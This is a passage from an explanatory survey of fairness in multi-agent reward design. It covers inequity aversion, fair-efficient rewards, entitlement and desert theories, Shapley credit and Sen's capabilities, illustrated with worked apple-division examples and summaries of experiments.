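A prefers allocation 2, B prefers allocation 3 and C prefers allocation 4. The three agents have the same formula and weights, so they disagree only because they occupy different places. Inequity aversion is therefore a personal preference. C would even give up one of its own 4 units to take 2 from each of the others, which violates the Pareto condition. Any α above 1 is enough for this.

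The preference is also self-centred, as Fehr and Schmidt put it. If one unit moves from A to B in allocation 2, giving (7, 7, 3), the gap between A and B disappears, but C's utility stays at −5. A telic egalitarian would count the transfer as an improvement.

Adding up the three utilities gives an impartial ranking, with allocation 3 first. The sum is the earlier formula for W with k = (α + β)/(n − 1) = 1.45. B's own ranking happens to match the impartial one, but A's and C's do not.

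### What people do

Fehr and Schmidt cite a 1989 experiment in which people ranked possible payoffs for themselves and another person. The participants strongly disliked earning less than the other person. Many also disliked earning more, but less strongly.

Much of the other evidence comes from the ultimatum game. A proposer offers a responder a share s of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they divide it as proposed, and if not, both get nothing. A selfish responder would accept any positive offer. In experiments, the great majority of offers lie between 40 and 50 percent, almost none are below 20 percent, and responders often reject low ones. Inequity aversion explains the rejections. A responder offered less than half gets a utility of s − α(1 − 2s) from accepting and 0 from rejecting, so they accept only if

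s ≥ α/(1 + 2α).

With α = 2, the lowest acceptable offer is 40 percent. However large α is, it never exceeds half.

It was harder to explain why the same sort of people appear selfish in markets. When several responders compete for one offer, they accept very unequal splits. Fehr and Schmidt point out that rejecting the offer no longer prevents the inequality if another responder will accept it. A single selfish responder can therefore lead strongly inequity-averse ones to act selfishly too, even though their preferences are the same as in the two-person game.

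Fehr and Charness (2024), in *Social Preferences*, note that neither altruism nor spite alone fits the evidence. People who divide money with a passive recipient give away about 20 percent on average, which raises the recipient's payoff. People who reject an ultimatum offer lower the proposer's payoff. Inequity aversion predicts both, since the giver is ahead and the person rejecting is behind. The function's linear form fits some details less well. It predicts that a person dividing money with a passive recipient will keep everything if β is below 0.5 and give exactly half if it is above, but some people choose amounts in between, as Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge.

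A selfish person has α = β = 0, so a model with freely chosen weights always fits the data at least as well as a model of pure selfishness. Researchers have therefore tried to measure the weights, in people and more recently in language models. *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) combined 289 estimates from 40 articles. The mean α was 0.467, with a 95 percent probability that the true value lies between 0.302 and 0.642, and the mean β was 0.331.

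These averages are much lower than the weights in the table. With the average weights, A would choose allocation 1, B allocation 2 and C allocation 3. Selfish agents would make the same choices, except that B would be indifferent between allocations 1 and 2. Nobody would choose allocation 4. But individuals can have much stronger feelings than the average, and Fehr and Schmidt think bargaining behaviour suggests that some people have an α as high as 4.

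Recent evidence also supports the envy term. *Guilt and Fairness* (Stringhi, 2026) studies a game in which a trustor decides whether to enter and a trustee can then share. Doubling the trustor's initial allocation cut the frequency of sharing from 44.1 to 20.3 percent. Stringhi attributes this drop mainly to trustees' dislike of having less than the trustor.

### Two rival models

Bolton and Ockenfels proposed a similar model at about the same time, in which an agent looks at its own payoff and its share of the total rather than comparing itself with each other agent. The agent is most content with an average share. If B gets 5 units out of 15, it is therefore equally content with (7, 5, 3) and (5, 5, 5). A Fehr-Schmidt agent in B's place prefers (5, 5, 5), because it dislikes being behind A and ahead of C.

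Charness and Rabin replaced the dislike of gaps with a concern for welfare. In the basic version of their model, an agent values its own payoff, the lowest payoff and the total. Allocation 3 is better than allocation 4 on all three counts, so such an agent never chooses allocation 4, whatever its place. In the two-person case, an agent who is behind puts a negative weight on the other's payoff in the Fehr-Schmidt model and a positive or zero weight in Charness and Rabin's.

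Fehr and Charness conclude that most people are either inequality averse or altruistic, and that only a minority are predominantly selfish. Some students in Andreoni and Miller's experiment gave up their own earnings to reduce another person's, which the basic Charness-Rabin model cannot explain. Charness and Rabin's extended model adds a response to other people's misconduct, but the recipients in that experiment had done nothing wrong.

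### Homo Egualis agents

de Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck (2008), in *Artificial agents learning human fairness*, gave the Fehr-Schmidt function to learning agents. They called them Homo Egualis agents, a name that economists had already used for inequity-averse people. Each agent learned how much of 100 units to demand. It kept a bell curve over possible demands and in each round compared the result of the curve's mean with that of a random draw. If the draw did better, the mean moved towards it, and if it did worse, the mean moved away.

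In the two-agent ultimatum game, only the proposer learned, while the responder rejected any offer that gave it negative utility. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.3, the lowest acceptable offer under the formula is 27.3 units. After 10,000 rounds, proposers offered 27.7 on average. When de Jong and colleagues removed the responder's option to reject, proposers kept all 100 units. In another experiment, the responder again could not reject offers, but β was 0.7, and proposers gave away half.

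This comparison distinguishes strategic offers from a preference for sharing. At β = 0.3, the offer is due entirely to the responder's envy, not the proposer's guilt. The proposer itself prefers to share only at β = 0.7. The offer of 27.7 is well below the roughly 40 percent that people offer on average, so the agents' behavior is closer to the model's prediction than to people's behavior.

Rejection also made learning difficult. The proposer does best by offering the lowest acceptable amount, but if it demands slightly more for itself, it gets nothing. In a game where both agents made demands at once, the standard learning rule never kept a valid solution for the full 10,000 rounds. De Jong and colleagues limited the size of each adjustment and made the learner favor the lower of two demands if both earned nothing. The agents then settled on about 48 units each in every run, and a version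 with smaller steps worked with 100 agents.

### Envy and guilt over time

In these bargaining games all payoffs arrive at once. In a Markov game, A may eat an apple at one step and B at the next, and comparing rewards step by step would record two inequalities although each got one apple. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, solved this by giving every agent a running record of its recent rewards, called a trace:

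e_j(t) = γλ·e_j(t − 1) + r_j(t),

where r_j(t) is agent j's reward at step t, γ is the discount factor and λ sets how fast old rewards fade. The agents then learn from

u_i(t) = r_i(t) − [α/(n − 1)]·Σ max(e_j(t) − e_i(t), 0) − [β/(n − 1)]·Σ max(e_i(t) − e_j(t), 0),

with both sums taken over the other agents. Each agent can see everyone's trace.

If γλ is 0.9, an apple adds 1 to the trace at first and 0.35 ten steps later. An agent that is one apple ahead of all the others incurs a penalty at every step, and these penalties add up to 10β. The best results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. With that β, the penalty for a one-apple lead is at most 0.05 at any one step but 0.5 in total, so one cannot compare these weights with those estimated for people.

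Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents in Clean Up, the river-cleaning game, and in Harvest. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby. The probability of regrowth is 0.05 per step if there are at least three apples within two squares and zero if there are none. In both games, an agent can fine another, which reduces its own reward by 1 and the target's by 50.

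Guilt helped in Clean Up. In groups of five guilty agents, two consistently cleaned and the total reward was high. Cleaning quickly reduces an agent's guilt because it produces apples for the others. Envy did not help, because fining another agent does not make cleaning more attractive.

In Harvest, guilt helped only a little. Its signal was noisy because it depended on exactly where the apples were. Envy helped a great deal, and one envious agent among five was enough. That agent fined others that ate too much, and they learned to hold back. The group kept far more apples growing, but lost a large part of the gain to fines.

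Guilty agents don't waste rewards on fines, but selfish agents can exploit them, so cooperation lasts only if most of the group is guilty.

### The fair-efficient reward

Jiang and Lu (2019), in *Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, objected that cooperation in social dilemmas can raise the total without making shares fair. They replaced each agent's reward with

F_i = (ū/c) / (ε + |u_i/ū − 1|),

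where u_i is agent i's average reward per step so far, ū is the average of these over all agents, c is the largest reward an agent can get in one step, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The top of the fraction rewards the group's efficiency. The bottom penalizes an agent for being above or below the average.

Jiang and Lu argue that if every agent maximizes this reward over unlimited time, the agents use all the resources and share them equally. This assumes the agents can divide the resources over time in any proportion. The example of the three agents shows why that assumption matters. In the table, each allocation is a long-run average, with ε = 0.1, as in the experiments, and c = 1, because c does not affect the order.

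| Allocation | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4 | **41.5** | 6.7 |
| 2 | 11.1 | 35.7 | 9.9 |
| 3 | 27.2 | 27.2 | 19.2 |
| 4 | **30.0** | 30.0 | **30.0** |

All three agents get a higher reward from allocation 4 than from allocation 3, so the reward favours levelling down. B gets its highest reward from allocation 1, because B's 6 units are close to the average, no matter how little C has. But if the agents can take turns receiving the three shares in allocation 1, each averages 6.33 units and gets a reward of 63.3. Equality then requires no waste, and the reward no longer favours levelling down.

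A single policy had trouble learning both efficiency and fairness, so Jiang and Lu gave each agent a controller that switches between several policies. The first is trained on the agent's own reward, and the others learn different ways of behaving, such as keeping away from the resource. In training, the controller learned to use the first policy when the agent had received less reward than average and the others when it had received more.

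In the first test, four agents shared a resource that only one could use at a time. In the second, ten agents grew larger and faster with every ghost they caught, so those that caught ghosts early kept catching more. The coefficient of variation in the table measures inequality and is 0 when all agents get the same amount.

| Agents | Shared resource: use | Shared resource: variation | Ghosts: total | Ghosts: variation | Ghosts: lowest |
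|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 96% | 1.57 | 791 | 0.86 | 1 |
| Inequity-averse | 72% | 0.69 | 702 | 0.80 | 2 |
| Fair-efficient, with controller | 90% | 0.17 | 830 | 0.06 | 79 |
| Fair-efficient, without controller | 57% | 0.22 | 251 | 0.06 | 23 |

The last row, which separates the two parts of the method, shows that the fair-efficient reward accounts for most of the equality and the controller for most of the efficiency. The comparison with inequity-averse agents is less informative, because Jiang and Lu gave those agents no controller and used the weights that had worked best for Hughes and colleagues in other games. Their agents also could not fine one another, which was how envy had helped in Harvest.

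### Whether these agents value equality

Hughes and colleagues mostly present inequity aversion as an aid to learning. An agent has trouble connecting defection with the harm it causes because the harm comes late. Guilt and envy change the agent's reward as soon as inequality appears. To test this explanation, they delayed the added reward. Guilt then stopped helping in Clean Up, and envy stopped helping in Harvest.

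The delay test shows that the timing of the signal matters, but not whether the agents care about equality, because any reward is harder to learn from when it comes late. The success in Harvest does not settle the question either. Hughes and colleagues judged it by total reward, apples eaten and how long the apples lasted, and a group can do well on all three with unequal shares.

Three simpler games come closer to testing preference. In each, two agents sit in separate rooms and affect each other only by pressing a button, so neither can retaliate. In the first game, one agent has all the apples and can send those it has not eaten to the other. Guilty agents did so significantly more often than selfish ones, although this could only reduce their own payoff. In the second, the agent with twice as many apples can create more for the other without reducing its own payoff, and guilty agents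 again pressed the button more often. In the third, the agent with fewer apples can destroy the other's remaining apples but gains nothing by doing so, and envious agents pressed the button.

Strategy cannot explain these choices, so the added reward did produce distributional preferences, but they are not preferences for equality in Temkin's sense. The envious agent is averse to a gap only when it is behind, and the guilty agent only when it is ahead. A clearer test would let a trained agent give up some of its own payoff to close a gap between two others, while its distance from their average stayed the same. The Fehr-Schmidt function gives an agent that is behind both of them no reason to do this, and the fair-efficient reward gives no agent a reason.

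## Contribution, entitlement and need

Temkin objects to inequality only where the worse off neither chose nor deserved their position. A list such as (8, 6, 3) shows how many units A, B and C each have, but not how they came to have them. It is the same whether A grew its 8 units, won them in a lottery or took them from C. On several views, judging whether an allocation is fair requires knowing how it came about or what each agent needs.

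Suppose A gathers 10 apples in 2 hours and B gathers 2 apples in 4 hours. An apple does each of them the same amount of good.

| Division of the 12 apples | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 6 | 6 |
| By output | 10 | 2 |
| By hours worked | 4 | 8 |

The total is 12 in every row, and maximin, the Nash product and the generalized Gini function all select (6, 6). They would also select it if B had gathered the 10 apples, because anonymity makes (10, 2) and (2, 10) equally good. Someone who wants A to have 10 apples because A gathered them rejects anonymity in this form, but they can still be impartial if they would give B the 10 apples had B gathered them.

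### Nozick and the history of holdings

The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed the purest historical view in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). It holds that people are entitled to what they justly acquired from the unowned world and to what its rightful owners voluntarily gave or sold them. It also includes a principle for repairing past injustices. Nozick limited acquisition with a condition adapted from John Locke, that taking something must not leave others worse off.

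People's entitlements can differ from their output. If A picks 10 apples and B picks 2 from trees that nobody owns, and plenty of fruit remains, each is entitled to what they picked. If B owns the trees and let A pick in return for half of A's harvest, A is entitled to 5 apples and B to 7.

Nozick called a principle historical if it depends on how an allocation arose, and patterned if it ties shares to some feature of people, such as merit or need. Maximin depends only on the final shares. Division by hours worked is both historical and patterned. Nozick's own theory is historical but not patterned, because people trade, gamble and give presents for many different reasons.

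Nozick's best-known argument starts from whatever distribution the reader thinks fair. The basketball player Wilt Chamberlain then signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from each ticket. A million people come to watch, and he ends up with $250,000, far more than anyone else. Similarly, suppose three agents hold allocation 3, (5, 5, 4), and B and C each give A one unit to hear A sing. They now have (7, 4, 3). Nozick asks how the result can be unfair if everyone was entitled to their first shares and the payments were voluntary. Yet anyone who insists on maximin must forbid the payments or keep reversing them.

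A defender of maximin can reply that the argument assumes what is in dispute, that a fair share includes the right to transfer all of it. The agents might have received their shares subject to a tax on large transfers. The payments may also leave people who took no part in them, such as the fans' children, worse off. And if B and C valued the song more than the unit each of them paid, (7, 4, 3) understates how well off they are. The argument does establish that a distributive pattern has to be actively maintained, since agents that are free to trade will not stay at (5, 5, 4) for long.

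### Desert, choice and need

On the desert view, an agent's share should match what it has done to merit it. Supporters of this view disagree about what counts as merit. A deserves 10 apples if merit is based on output, but 4 if it is based on effort, measured in hours.

Luck egalitarians accept inequalities that result from people's choices and reject those that result from their circumstances. On this view, the fair division depends on why A picked 10 apples and B picked 2. If both chose their hours, but A picks faster only because A is tall, the fair division is (4, 8). If they are equally able and B spent most of the 4 hours asleep, (10, 2) is fair because the difference reflects B's choice.

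The second verdict looks harsh if B will starve on 2 apples. A claim of need depends on what an agent requires, regardless of what it did. Suppose A needs 2 apples to get through the day and B needs 7. Meeting both needs takes 9 apples and leaves 3. Dividing those 3 equally gives (3.5, 8.5), and dividing them by output gives (4.5, 7.5). Unlike Parfit's priority, need has a threshold, so B's special claim ends at the seventh apple. Dividing by need also requires a rule for shortages. With only 6 apples, dividing in proportion to need gives (1.33, 4.67) and leaves both short, while meeting A's need in full leaves B with 4.

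### Estimating which ideal a person holds

A person's choices reflect both what they think fair and how much they care about it. Cappelen, Hole and colleagues, in *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals* (2007), separated the two with the function

V = γ·y − β·(y − m)²/(2X),

where X is the income to be divided, y is the amount the person keeps, m is the amount they consider their fair share, γ is the weight on money and β the weight on fairness. Unless the person wants everything, V is highest at y = m + (γ/β)·X. The three ideals in the study set m as follows:

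- Strict egalitarians set it at half of X.
- Liberal egalitarians, who hold people responsible only for their choices, set it at the person's share of the total investment, times X.
- Libertarians set it at whatever the person produced. (The study cites Nozick for this ideal, although he tied shares to titles and not to output as such.)

With hours as the investment, these are the three divisions of the apples.

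One choice is not enough to tell which ideal a person holds. If A keeps 7.2 of the 12 apples, A may be a strict egalitarian with γ/β = 0.1, or a liberal egalitarian who cares less about fairness, with γ/β = 0.27. If A instead works 4 hours and B works 2, with the same output, the strict egalitarian still keeps 7.2 but the liberal egalitarian keeps 11.2.

The experiment created such contrasts among 96 first-year students at a Norwegian business school. Each received 300 kroner, about $50, and a random rate of return that doubled or quadrupled their investment. They invested in two games with different partners, then proposed how to divide each pair's income. A random draw of one game and one of the two partners' proposals determined each student's payment. Only a libertarian would consider unequal shares fair when partners had invested equally at different rates, and only a strict egalitarian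 would insist on equal shares when they had invested different amounts at the same rate.

Cappelen and colleagues could not classify most students individually, because 75 of them offered less than any of the three ideals required. They instead estimated the share of the group that held each ideal. Their model gives the probability of each possible proposal for any ideal and any weight on fairness, and they looked for the mix of ideals and weights that made the actual proposals most probable.

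In the best fit, 43.5 percent of the students were strict egalitarians, 38.1 percent were liberal egalitarians and 18.4 percent were libertarians. The first two figures have standard errors of about 9 points, so it is uncertain which of those groups is larger. Leaving out any one of the three ideals made the fit much worse. More than half of the students took investment into account, so a dislike of unequal payoffs, as in the Fehr-Schmidt function, cannot explain their behaviour. The students also varied widely in the weight they gave to fairness. About 35 percent cared so little about it that they mostly offered nothing, 35 percent mostly followed their ideal, and the rest fell in between.

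The students also showed little sign of picking whichever ideal paid them best in each situation. They asked for 73 percent when the ideals disagreed and 71 percent when they agreed, a difference that could easily be chance. Picking the best-paying ideal would have justified keeping 59.3 percent on average when the ideals disagreed and 50 percent when they agreed.

### Need against entitlement

In *Needs vs entitlements*, Cappelen, Moene and colleagues (2011) added need to the design. They matched 391 students in Norway, Germany, Uganda and Tanzania. The students typed a text for 30 minutes at a randomly assigned price per correct word, then divided each pair's earnings. Students in the two rich countries typed about three times as much as those in the two poor ones, so the needier partner had usually earned less.

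Students in the rich countries gave poorer partners far more than those partners had earned. Equal sharing would have the same effect, but it would not explain why these students gave more to partners who had contributed more. On average, they gave about the same share to rich and poor partners, although the poor ones had contributed much less, so a poor partner got more than a rich partner who had contributed the same amount. In the fitted model, removing the concern for need reduces gifts from rich to poor countries by almost a third. The study inferred need from the wealth of a student's country instead of measuring it for each student. Audits of language models mostly leave out both need and merit.

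Students in the rich countries gave need less weight than students in the poor countries, which suggests that people tend to prefer the moral view that benefits them.

### Luck and merit in sixty countries

Later experiments removed self-interest by asking spectators to divide other people's earnings. In the design described in *Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022), two workers do the same job, and one gets $6 and the other nothing, either by lottery or because the first was more productive. A spectator may then redistribute the money.

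Each spectator sees only one case, so the researchers calculate the share of each type by subtraction. Suppose 80 percent of a country's spectators accept some inequality based on productivity and 35 percent accept it when it comes from a lottery. The country then has 20 percent egalitarians, 35 percent libertarians and 45 percent meritocrats, who accept inequality based on productivity but not on a lottery. By this method, the United States and Norway have similar shares of meritocrats, but the United States has many more libertarians and Norway many more egalitarians.

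Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2020) ran the experiment with about 65,000 people in 60 countries for *Fairness Across the World*. In this early draft, spectators accepted a Gini index 0.26 higher when the inequality was based on productivity, but only 0.05 higher when redistribution wasted half of the money. The source of the inequality mattered much more to them than the cost of removing it, which is economists' usual defense of inequality.

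The final study appeared in September 2026. According to *Luck or merit?*, AlphaGalileo's press release on the study, most people in China and India opposed redistributing gains that came from luck. Almås and colleagues suggest that researchers' focus on merit may reflect a Western outlook. A designer who wants an agent to divide resources as people would must therefore choose which population's preferences it should follow.

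The three types also leave many people out. Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?* that 44.3 percent of 271 MBA students at Cornell University fitted none of them. Many of these students redistributed more when a coin flip decided the winner than when performance did, but still let the coin-flip winner keep more than half.

People who reward performance do not necessarily reward it in proportion. *Fairness in Winner-Take-All Competitions*, a summary from the Norwegian School of Economics (NHH), describes experiments with more than 7,000 Americans. They accepted more inequality when performance had decided the winner than when luck had. This was true even when the winner led by the smallest possible margin, so that dividing by output would have given the two competitors almost the same amount.

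### Records and credit

An artificial agent needs different information to follow each of these views. Nozick's view requires a record of who first took each thing and who agreed to each transfer. Desert requires a record of output or effort, and luck egalitarianism also requires a record of the options each agent had. A reward based on any of these records depends on history as well as the current state. Distribution by need requires no history, but it requires a measure of what each agent must have.

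Desert based on output also requires a rule for assigning credit when agents work together. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed the standard one in 1953. Imagine that the agents join the group one at a time, and credit each with the amount its arrival adds to the output. An agent's Shapley value is its average credit over all the orders in which they could join:

φ_i = Σ [ |S|!·(n − |S| − 1)!/n! ]·[ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

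where the sum runs over every group S that does not include agent i, |S| is the number of agents in S, n is the number of agents in all, and v(S) is what group S can produce alone.

Suppose C joins A and B and brings a ladder. A gathers 10 apples alone and 16 with the ladder. B gathers 2 with or without it, and C gathers none. All three together gather 18.

| Order of joining | Added by A | Added by B | Added by C |
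|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| A, C, B | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| B, A, C | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| B, C, A | 16 | 2 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 16 | 2 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 16 | 2 | 0 |
| **Average** | **13** | **2** | **3** |

The credits add up to 18. The difference reward, which compares the group's output with and without each agent, would credit A with 16, B with 2 and C with 6. These add up to 24 rather than 18, so the difference reward can serve as a training signal but not as a way to divide the apples.

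Shapley proved that only his rule meets four conditions: the credits add up to the total, agents who contribute alike get equal credit, an agent who never adds anything gets none, and an agent's credit for two separate jobs is the sum of its credits for each. The main practical difficulty is knowing what every group would have produced, including groups that never worked together. Twenty agents can form more than a million groups, but the credits can be estimated from a random sample of the orders in which agents could join.

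The rule also doesn't determine who is entitled to the ladder, so somebody has to settle that before the calculation starts. C gets 3 apples even if C only owns the ladder and does no work. If the ladder were common property, A could gather 16 apples without C, and C's credit would be zero.

### Comparisons weighted by impact

Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi (2023), in *Environmental-Impact Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built a measure of contribution into learning agents. They started from the guilt and envy terms of Hughes and colleagues, which compare running records of rewards, and multiplied each other agent's record by its estimated impact. The guilt penalty becomes

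[β/(n − 1)]·Σ max(e_i − d_ij·e_j, 0),

where e_i and e_j are the two agents' reward records and d_ij, between 0 and 1, is agent j's impact as agent i estimates it. To find d_ij, agent i uses a neural network that predicts the main features of what it will observe next from everyone's last actions. It then deletes agent j from the network's input and measures how much the prediction changes.

In Clean Up, five guilty agents with this weighting collected a total reward of 663, compared with 432 for guilty agents without it and 484 for selfish agents. In Harvest, four guilty agents with the weighting collected 686, compared with 495 without it and 622 for selfish agents. The unweighted guilty agents did worse than the selfish ones in both games, which Hughes and colleagues had not found, so the selfish agents are the harder baseline to beat. With a different learning algorithm, all the methods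 did about equally well in Harvest.

This preference makes an agent feel guiltier towards those who contribute less, so it does not reward contribution. Suppose an agent with a record of 4 compares itself with a cleaner and an idler, each with a record of 2. If the cleaner's impact is 1 and the idler's is 0.25, the gaps are 4 − 2 = 2 and 4 − 0.5 = 3.5. The agent feels guiltier towards the idler, although the cleaner has the stronger claim on the desert view. Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi intended this, because they want agents to take more responsibility for those who contribute less. The measure also counts any change as impact, so an agent that strips a patch of apples bare may score as high as one that cleans the river. An agent with a preference based on desert would compare what each agent has received with what a credit rule assigns to it.

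### Unearned ability and joint production

Rawls objected to rewarding contribution on the grounds that nobody deserves their natural talents. If A picks 5 apples an hour because A is tall, the allocation (10, 2) rewards A's height. Rewarding effort instead doesn't fully avoid the problem, because upbringing and circumstances also affect how hard people try. Nozick replied that a person can have a valid claim without deserving everything it is based on.

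*They Never Had a Chance* (Dong, Huang and Lien, 2022) reports that people's judgments of merit depend on where differences in performance come from. But Andre (2021) found that people do not correct for the effect of unequal circumstances on choices, because what would have happened under equal circumstances is uncertain.

The objection is stronger for artificial agents. A robot's hardware determines its speed and its training determines how long it works, but the robot chose neither its hardware nor its training. A luck egalitarian who treats both as circumstances must support equal division, unless the robots act for owners whose choices can justify unequal claims.

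A separate difficulty with joint production is that there may be no fact about who produced what. Of the 18 apples, 6 exist only because A and C worked together. Suppose B gets 2 apples and A and C share the other 16, with at least 10 for A. However A and C split the remaining 6, no agent or group could do better by working separately from the rest. The Shapley value gives them 3 each because neither could have produced the 6 without the other. Someone who thinks that climbing the ladder merits more than lending it can reject equal credit without being mistaken about who did what.

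An agent's credit also depends on what its presence is compared with. Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi stress that removing an agent differs from leaving it idle in place, since an idle agent can still block a path. If C would reduce the others' harvest by 2 apples by standing idle, then C's contribution is 2 apples larger when compared with idling than with absence. Two observers with the same complete record of the day's work could therefore credit C differently.

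## What is measured, over what time, and among whom

Every rule described so far starts from a list of numbers such as (8, 6, 3). Whoever applies the rule must first decide what the numbers measure, over what period to add them up, and which agents belong on the list. These decisions can change the verdict more than the choice of formula does.

### Resources, utility or capabilities

Agents with equal shares may be able to do very different things with them. In *Equality of What?*, Sen (1979) compared several measures by applying them to a disabled man who gets half as much utility from any income as someone who is easily pleased.

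Suppose A and C divide 12 units. A gets a utility of √x from x units, and C, who is disabled, gets half as much utility from the same number of units. C also has to spend 4 units on a wheelchair to be as mobile as A.

| Measure | Rule | Units for A | Units for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | Greatest total | 9.6 | 2.4 |
| Utility | Leximin | 2.4 | 9.6 |
| Resources | Leximin | 6 | 6 |
| Mobility | Leximin | 4 | 8 |

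Leximin gives C 9.6, 6 or 8 units, depending on the measure.

Maximising total utility favours A, who gets more utility from each unit. Applying leximin to utility avoids this, but gives extra income to people who need champagne and caviar to be as content as others are with a sandwich and a beer. Rawls refused to compensate people for expensive tastes, and instead measured primary goods, things he presumed every rational person wants, such as rights, opportunities, income and the social bases of self-respect. But a disabled man with an average income lacks none of these, so the difference principle gives him nothing extra. Rawls defended this by saying that hard cases arouse pity, which can distract our moral perception. Sen answered that leaving them out may guarantee the opposite mistake, and that ordinary differences in health, climate and body size also affect what people can do with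 their goods.

He then gave C a cheerful disposition. If it adds a constant 1.22 to C's utility, A and C are equally happy with 6 units each, so leximin applied to utility no longer gives C anything extra. Maximizing total utility still gives him only 2.4 units, because his disposition doesn't change how much utility a further unit adds. Yet he is no more mobile than before. Sen concluded that utility and primary goods both miss what he called basic capabilities, the things a person is able to do, such as moving about, meeting nutritional needs and taking part in the life of the community.

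Capabilities are harder to measure than income, because someone has to decide how to weigh mobility against nutrition. Sen accepted that the weights will depend on the society. He also pointed out that an index of capabilities does not settle which formula to use, since one can maximize its total or apply leximin to it. Most of the learning agents described so far count apples or points. The RAWL·E agents come closest to measuring capabilities, because they compare how many days each agent can survive.

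### Which comparisons each rule needs

If the numbers measure utility, it may not make sense to compare A's with C's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes three kinds of comparison. A unit comparison shows how large C's gain is relative to A's loss. A level comparison shows whether C is worse off than A. A zero comparison shows whether an agent is above or below some fixed point, such as a poverty line.

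Maximizing the total requires comparing the size of gains and losses across agents (unit comparisons), but not how well off the agents are (level comparisons). Maximin and leximin require only level comparisons. The generalized Gini function requires both, because it sorts the agents by level and then takes a weighted sum. The Nash product requires neither, but it needs a zero point for each agent.

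The table shows which of the four allocations each rule selects after a change in the numbers.

| Change | Greatest total | Leximin | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Multiply C's numbers by 10 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Add 10 to C's numbers | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Take the square root of everyone's numbers | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Multiplying C's rewards by ten turns the four allocations into (12, 6, 10), (8, 6, 30), (5, 5, 40) and (3, 3, 30). The greatest-total rule now selects allocation 3 and leximin selects allocation 1, the reverse of their earlier choices. Adding 10 to C's rewards instead does not change which allocation has the greatest total, because every gain and loss stays the same size, but it does change C's level and zero point.

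In a learning environment, the designer picks the reward scale, often for convenience. A selfish agent's behaviour doesn't reveal the right scale, because multiplying all its rewards by ten leaves its best policy unchanged.

A designer could put all the agents on a common scale by giving each a 0 for its worst option and a 1 for its best. The four allocations then have totals of 2, 2.22, 1.89 and 0.67, so allocation 2 comes first. But the scale depends on which options are available. If the agents could also choose (0, 0, 13), allocation 1 would come first, with a total of 2 against 1.83 for allocation 2, even though the new option's total is only 1.

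Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, raise a more basic objection to methods that give every agent equal say. Such methods can give a digital thermostat the same weight as a complex mind, and they ignore the emotions people ordinarily use to judge how strongly someone wants something. Weighting agents by bargaining power would avoid giving the thermostat equal say, but Shulman and Bostrom warn that this comes close to "might makes right".

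Measuring resources or capabilities makes comparison easier, since anyone can count berries or check whether an agent can reach a tree. But a count of berries may not reflect what they do for each agent, which was Sen's objection to primary goods.

### Before or after the coin toss

Suppose a coin toss gives one of two agents 10 units and the other nothing. Each agent's expected return is 5 units, so the minimum of the expected returns is 5. But someone gets nothing whichever way the coin lands, so the expected minimum is 0. Economists call the first measure *ex ante* (before the chance event) and the second *ex post* (after it).

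| Policy | Minimum of expected returns | Expected minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Give A 10 units | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin for 10 units | 5 | 0 |
| Give each agent 5 units | 5 | 5 |

The toss scores as well as an equal split in the first column and as badly as giving the prize to A outright in the second, so neither column distinguishes all three policies.

The economist Peter Diamond raised the second problem with Harsanyi's argument for the greatest total in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967), a comment on Harsanyi's article. He objected that it can be better to toss a coin for a prize than to hand it to one person. A parent with one sweet and two children may well think so. Harsanyi's conditions imply that the toss cannot be better. If it is equally good for either child to get the sweet, the value of the toss is the average of two equal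 numbers, which is the same number.

The economist Peter Hammond defended Harsanyi by asking what the parent should do after the toss. She still has one sweet and two children. If tossing a coin was fairer than just handing over the sweet, it still is, so she should toss again, and so on for ever. Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal replied that her decision can depend on the past, so a toss already made counts. This seems right, because the child who lost a fair toss has no complaint that a second toss would resolve, but it means that a fair parent has to remember the toss.

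Two other replies keep Harsanyi's sum. The first describes outcomes more fully, so that losing a fair toss differs from being passed over. This works, but almost any pattern of choice then counts as consistent, unless something limits which differences may matter. The second lets individuals depart from expected utility theory in how they value chances. If each child values an even chance of 10 units as much as 6 units for certain, the toss is worth 12 units in total, while giving the prize directly to either child is worth 10.

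The same problem affects functions that economists have fitted to people's choices. According to *Fairness risk preferences and independence impossibility theorems*, the models of Charness and Rabin and of Andreoni and Miller fail to reflect this kind of fairness when researchers use expected utility to extend them to lotteries.

If A, B and C are interchangeable, a policy can assign the three shares by lot, and each agent's expected return is then highest under allocation 1. Maximin applied to expected returns therefore selects allocation 1, as maximizing the total does.

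Tu, Adulyasak and Delage (2026), in *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, prove a general version of this. Their theorem covers any fairness function, such as maximin or the generalized Gini function, that meets three conditions. The score must rise with the agents' returns, it must not depend on which agent gets which return, and a mixture of two lists of returns must score at least as high as the average of their scores. If agents swap roles at random under any policy, each agent's expected return becomes the average, and the fairness score does not fall. One can therefore look for the highest average return among policies that treat all agents alike. In one application, a platform sets prices and sends taxis around New York. The method decides how many drivers take each action and then assigns individual drivers at random, so that no driver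 is favoured.

This standard is reasonable for taxi drivers, because good and bad assignments tend to even out over many trips, but it is much less reassuring for a patient who enters a single draw for a kidney.

### Why fair turn-taking needs memory

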